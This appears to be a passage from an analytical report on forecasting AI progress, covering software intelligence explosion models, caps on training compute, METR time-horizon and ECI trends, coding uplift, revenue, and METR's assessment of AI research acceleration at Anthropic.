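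The record is most misleading when developers replace a recipe just before it stops improving. Suppose today's recipe would stop improving after three steps, but developers switch shortly before then to one that continues at the old rate. If the forecaster converts the results into effective compute using the old recipe's extrapolated line, effective compute appears to grow at an unbroken 1.2 OOMs a year, and nobody observes the old recipe's limit. Steady growth over many years is therefore good evidence that researchers have kept finding improvements, but much weaker evidence that any one recipe could have produced the whole rise.

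### A software intelligence explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, AIs improve AI software, and progress accelerates even without more hardware. This resembles case 4, but with far more research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so the first AIs able to do all AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months. The two main obstacles it considers are a fixed amount of compute for experiments and the months needed to train each new model. It finds plausible ways around both, such as better algorithms that reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

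Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put numbers on the feedback. They start with AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and guess that this makes software progress 8 times faster (with a range from 2 to 32). What happens next depends mainly on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles:

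next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

Here p measures how much faster software improves when more researchers work in parallel. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Davidson and Houlden's median values are 1.2 for r and 0.3 for p, so at first each doubling is about 3% quicker than the one before. In their model, r falls as software approaches its limits, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

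With the median settings, software doubles about 26 times in the first year. Davidson and Houlden assume four doublings a year before automation and attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so 26 doublings equal a little over three years of overall progress. Across all their simulations, they find about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

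The paper assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has recently. It acknowledges that this leaves out both a radical new method and a stall, and that its range is therefore too narrow at both ends. At the upper limit, the assumption has to hold across 16 orders of magnitude of software improvement. If the first fully automated research system takes 10^28 FLOP to train, as the paper supposes, software that much better would produce, with the same compute, AI that the earlier recipe could match only with 10^44 FLOP.

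A change of slope could determine whether progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden count a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. They attribute 0.5 of a doubling to the resulting AI taking less compute to run, and 1.5 to it being more capable. If each OOM of effective compute added only half as much capability, as in case 2, the 1.5 would fall to 0.75. After their other adjustments, r would then be about 0.75 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow down from the start. If each OOM added twice as much capability, as in case 3, r would be about 2.1, and progress would accelerate sharply.

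How long a stall lasts depends on whether it comes before or after AIs can do AI research. If today's training methods level off before then, people have to find the new method, which takes five years in the model. If they level off afterwards, the search takes about seven and a half months, assuming the eightfold speed-up applies to it. The speed-up may be smaller if each insight depends on the one before. In Davidson and Houlden's model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, while having each researcher think 30 times faster makes it 5.5 times as fast. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* also finds that limits on doing research in parallel could delay extremely rapid progress even after automation.

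Scale-dependent algorithms may also weaken the explosion. Past software progress may have owed much to growing training runs, but hardware is fixed during the explosion. In its newsletter, Epoch AI argues that existing models leave this out and so exaggerate what research alone can achieve. Davidson and Houlden make a rough correction for it. They compare a 9-month doubling time for efficiency in image recognition with a 16-month doubling time measured at a fixed level of capability, and cut r from 3 to 1.7. They then lower it to 1.2 to allow for worsening returns. Without the hardware correction, the same steps would give an r of about 2.1. If constant hardware cut software progress to a third instead, r would be about 0.7.

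Forethought also makes the opposite case, that some algorithms may become useful only above a certain scale, so each increase in compute makes more of them useful. An explosion that began when training runs used 10^32 FLOP could produce algorithms that would have been worthless at 10^27. Past progress at smaller scales would be weak evidence of how many such algorithms there are or how much they help. Forethought compares this to the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do many things that no other primate's can.

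The first argument has better support because it rests on measurements of the LSTM and the Transformer, though these cover a narrow range of compute. The second is mainly a reason not to rely on past trends, and nobody has taken measurements at 10^32 FLOP. Together, the two arguments somewhat lower the most likely value of r and make very high values harder to rule out.

An Epoch AI newsletter post weighs similar considerations and concludes that an explosion is less likely than its writer had thought, but still gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. One reason is that most estimates of r assume threefold software progress a year, while the writer thinks tenfold is closer. Another is that AIs might improve their successors mainly by building better data and training tasks, which may depend less on scale.

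### Caps on training compute

Some proposals would slow AI by limiting the compute developers may use in a training run. Such a limit relies on a forecast of what developers will be able to train below it. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring those above 10^22. Better software makes the models that can be trained under a fixed cap more capable every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022. If software became three times as efficient each year, about 1,000 would be enough in 2024.

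*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of software progress that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table shows how long a cap of 10^24 FLOP on training runs would block a system that takes 10^28 FLOP to train today, the amount in Davidson and Houlden's example. The last column gives the time if software progress, in orders of magnitude a year, halves when the largest runs stop growing.

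| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until the system fits under the cap | Years if progress is half as fast under a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8.4 | 17 |
| 10-fold | 4 | 8 |
| 60-fold | 2.2 | 4.5 |

Scale dependence therefore makes a cap more effective than the usual estimates imply. Forethought concludes that it also weakens the case for banning research alongside a cap. Scher and colleagues call such a ban controversial but necessary.

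A cap on training runs does not prevent researchers from inventing new methods in small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pre-training innovations behind the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. A quarter took almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The count includes only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale, though researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully. The compute behind a typical innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap might slow future research more than it would have slowed past research.

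All the dates in the table assume gradual progress. A new method that needed 10,000 times less compute would bring the system under the cap at once, perhaps with little warning. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, and that a different kind of AI will do so with about a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. Taking GPT-4 as the baseline, that is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or a fiftieth of the proposed cap. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to afford such training, so knowing what happens in the largest data centres would help only slightly. The prediction rests on Byrnes's view of how the brain computes, and the evidence for the exact figure is thin. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, writing that their agreement would not be robust to a successful alternative to deep learning.

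Regulators can lower a compute threshold as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can update the one in the EU's AI Act without a full vote in parliament. Lowering the threshold works for gradual progress, provided regulators can measure it, but it works less well after a breakthrough, because a lower threshold covers many more computers. Barnett rates the arrival of a much more efficient method as almost impossible to reverse.

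A cap on training compute can also become less effective if current training methods level off. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers what happens if pre-training alone stops producing large gains. Companies would turn to other methods, such as using more compute when a model runs, and a rule that counts only training compute would miss much of the resulting progress. The paper therefore also discusses the monitoring of data, the compute used to run models, and new algorithms.

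*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes the opposite approach to a cap. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it aims to delay superintelligence until 2040. Forethought notes that the plan would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. The hope is that most improvement will then come from compute, which governments can see and control.

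In the illustrative model, half of software progress is scale-dependent, meaning it comes from existing algorithms that gain value as compute grows. Six orders of magnitude (OOMs) of extra hardware would therefore bring three OOMs of software progress even if all invention stopped, so effective compute would grow by nine OOMs instead of six. The extra compute would also make new algorithms easier to notice. Forethought points out that if nobody had yet invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it.

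Critics of the plan also worry that researchers will publish a far more efficient algorithm that secret projects could use. Its defenders reply that the plan includes serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress and would steer companies towards improvements that spread less easily, such as large collections of training tasks or algorithms that need a lot of compute. A secret project with few chips would gain little if most future improvements are of that kind. But if the next important method works well on a small computer, limiting large training runs would provide much less time than an effective-compute forecast suggests.

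## Forecasting from measured capability and research speed

Forecasters can avoid asking what an old training recipe would do at enormous scale by extrapolating trends over time in measurements of the systems companies build. Four common measures are the length of task an AI can complete, its score on a combined index of benchmarks, how much it speeds up programmers, and how much customers pay for it.

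### Time horizon

To measure a time horizon, METR gives people and AIs the same tasks and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people take. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its set of tasks in early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

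A working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings above 27 hours. AI would reach it around September 2027 at the recent rate, or in mid-2028 at METR's original rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gave a later date, 2029, before allowing for any slowdown.

The measurements have become less precise as models have improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that in early 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. At the tenfold rate, a 12-hour horizon would have grown to around 70 hours by November. The new tasks therefore probably give lower figures than the old ones, so a forecaster can't simply join the two sets of results.

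The measure also mainly covers work that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. If that is right, some of the recent growth came from expanding reinforcement learning from a tiny share, which developers can do only once.

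### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI rests on a statistical model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(capability − difficulty))).

The constant k sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Fitting all the scores together puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, so the index can keep rising after models reach the maximum score on any single benchmark.

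In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the leading score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. At that rate, the best model would have scored about 165 in early November. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174.

When the AI Futures Project switched its display from effective compute to the ECI that month, it pointed out that effective compute needs a capability measure anyway, because estimating how much compute an old recipe would need to match a model requires a way to tell when two models are equally capable. The project still converts between the two linearly. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as Redwood Research estimates, a rise of 15 ECI points a year works out to about 13 points per OOM. The rise from 161 to 174 then counts as one OOM of effective compute in three months, whether it came from a larger training run, better practice tasks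 or a new algorithm.

### Coding uplift

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines the speed-up for technical work as a whole. AI provides a fourfold speed-up if a company would value it as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast without it.

An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so Lifland and colleagues extrapolate uplift minus 1. If this quantity doubles every T months, the time until uplift rises from u₀ to a target u is

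T × log₂((u − 1) / (u₀ − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20 for the Automated Coder. Reaching that target takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Using the full AI Futures Model's target of 32 would add less than four months, and the starting values affect the date more.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Date uplift reaches 20 |
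|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

The first row uses the top of the range from a METR study, which found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. At the other extreme, Anthropic employees' average estimate of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, their estimates mean uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months.

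Surveys of this kind are weak evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised one that Anthropic had used in a risk report, citing its sample size, its coarse questions and earlier research showing how badly people judge their own speed-up. Code output is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the eightfold figure still implies researchers became more than twice as productive, if each line of code is as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

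### Revenue

Revenue is the one measure that depends on customers rather than researchers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold per year in early 2026.

Much of the apparent acceleration in total revenue comes from Anthropic's growing share of it. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company earns $9 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays the same. A capability trend can accelerate in the same way when a fast-improving stage, such as reinforcement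 learning, becomes a larger part of training.

To forecast from revenue, the AI Futures Project assumes that the leading company's revenue grows exponentially with the ECI. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point increase in the ECI. The forecaster then has to guess how much a company would be earning when it first has an Automated Coder. Revenue also depends on prices and on the share of compute a company uses to serve customers, neither of which measures capability.

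### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All four measures describe results, whereas METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigates what causes them at one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

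The main estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes models the company hasn't released. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

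Part of the rise may have been a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that scores jumped with Mythos and otherwise rose at the old rate, though the unreleased models make this hard to maintain. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted quite well. Mythos belongs to a new and larger family of models. If size caused the jump, it is evidence that scaling still works, but it shouldn't count towards a faster yearly trend.

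METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that training isn't the only use of compute. Once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and the argument uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

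labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45.

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other developers. The redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be the most useful part for judging the scaling assumption because they might show whether Anthropic's gains came from ordinary improvements, algorithms that work better at larger scales, or a major new method.

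Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

### Cotra's estimate of the speed-up in labour

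Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company reaches when capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has probably crossed this threshold already. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

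Cotra then infers how much AI must be helping each researcher. Suppose, in round numbers, that hardware and software each added 0.6 OOMs of effective compute a year before the acceleration. If the total doubles from 1.2 to 2.4 OOMs a year while hardware keeps its old pace, software must add 1.8 OOMs, three times as much as before. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise ninefold. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

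This calculation depends on the scaling assumption, because it treats each OOM of effective compute as adding the same amount of capability as before. If better reinforcement learning has made each OOM add one and a half times as much, then doubling the speed of capability progress takes 1.6 OOMs a year instead of 2.4. Software has to supply 1.0 of these, which is 1.7 times its old rate, and labour has to rise only 2.8-fold. The same benchmark scores are therefore consistent with AI that makes researchers nine times as productive or less than three times. The staff's estimates support the higher figure, but they have the weaknesses that METR found in the earlier survey.

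Tom Davidson similarly argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that part of the recent speed-up comes from progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning, and not from extra research effort. He still considers the METR report strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. A doubling of speed rules out the strictest view of compute bottlenecks, in which extra labour hardly helps. But Anthropic's training runs were still growing, so the result doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve if the runs stopped growing.

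### The new forecast dates

Forecasts for the Automated Coder had been moving earlier all year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, their medians were November 2027 and January 2030, and Halstead's was January 2029. The forecasts differed far more at the late end of their ranges than at the median. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance of arrival after October 2070.

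In August, forecasts based on the time horizon, uplift and revenue had produced similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Three months later, METR's figures surprised them. If scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three sets, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. So the agreement between methods was a poor guide to how far off they might be, probably because the same people had chosen the parameters for all three methods from overlapping evidence.

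In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now focus on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They all expect it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

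| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of research tasks at each level of automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software intelligence explosion | During 2027 |
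| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These methods rely on much of the same evidence, most of it from one company over about a year, so an error in METR's estimate or the employees' reports would affect several rows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

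### New methods inside the trend

A trend in calendar time includes every new method researchers found, so it doesn't show that any one recipe scaled. If training compute grew no faster than before, the acceleration in METR's result came from better recipes. In the round numbers above, hardware's share of the growth in effective compute fell from a half to a quarter. Capability growth at Anthropic therefore depends less on running a known recipe at a larger scale than it did two years ago. This isn't evidence against the scaling assumption, since a company can improve a recipe that would have kept working at larger scale without the changes. A direct test would be to train a model with the recipe of October 2025 and the compute of October 2026, and compare it with the model Anthropic actually built.

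Extending the trend assumes that new methods will keep arriving at the past rate, but there have been too few to estimate that rate precisely. If the Transformer and reinforcement learning for reasoning were the two major new methods of the ten years to 2026 (the second is debatable), and such methods arrive at random, the best estimate is one every five years. That gives a 45% chance of at least one in the next three years, but with only two events, the 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from 7% to 89%. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, and speeds up the search for new methods as much as it speeds up ordinary improvements, the central estimate rises to 70%.

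The central estimate for a single year is only 18%, so forecasts for 2027 depend mainly on today's recipe continuing to work with ordinary improvements and a few times more compute. This assumption is much weaker than the one behind a forecast of 10^35 FLOP. It stays close to the range in which researchers have tested scaling curves, and the recent trends directly support it. A forecast for 2035 requires either a recipe that lasts for many more OOMs or several new methods, and a trend from the past two years provides little evidence about the chance of either.

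Forecasters also can't use calendar trends to work out what would happen if investors cut spending or governments capped training runs, because the trends don't separate out the contribution of compute. All these measures also become harder to use beyond human level. METR can't time people on tasks that no person can do, and uplift stops being meaningful once a company no longer needs programmers. Revenue growth is limited by the size of the world economy. Anthropic's revenue was in the range of $10 billion a year in early 2026, and if it kept growing tenfold annually, it would roughly equal world economic output by 2030. To forecast beyond the Superhuman AI Researcher, Lifland and colleagues use the AI Futures Model, which still calculates capability from effective compute.
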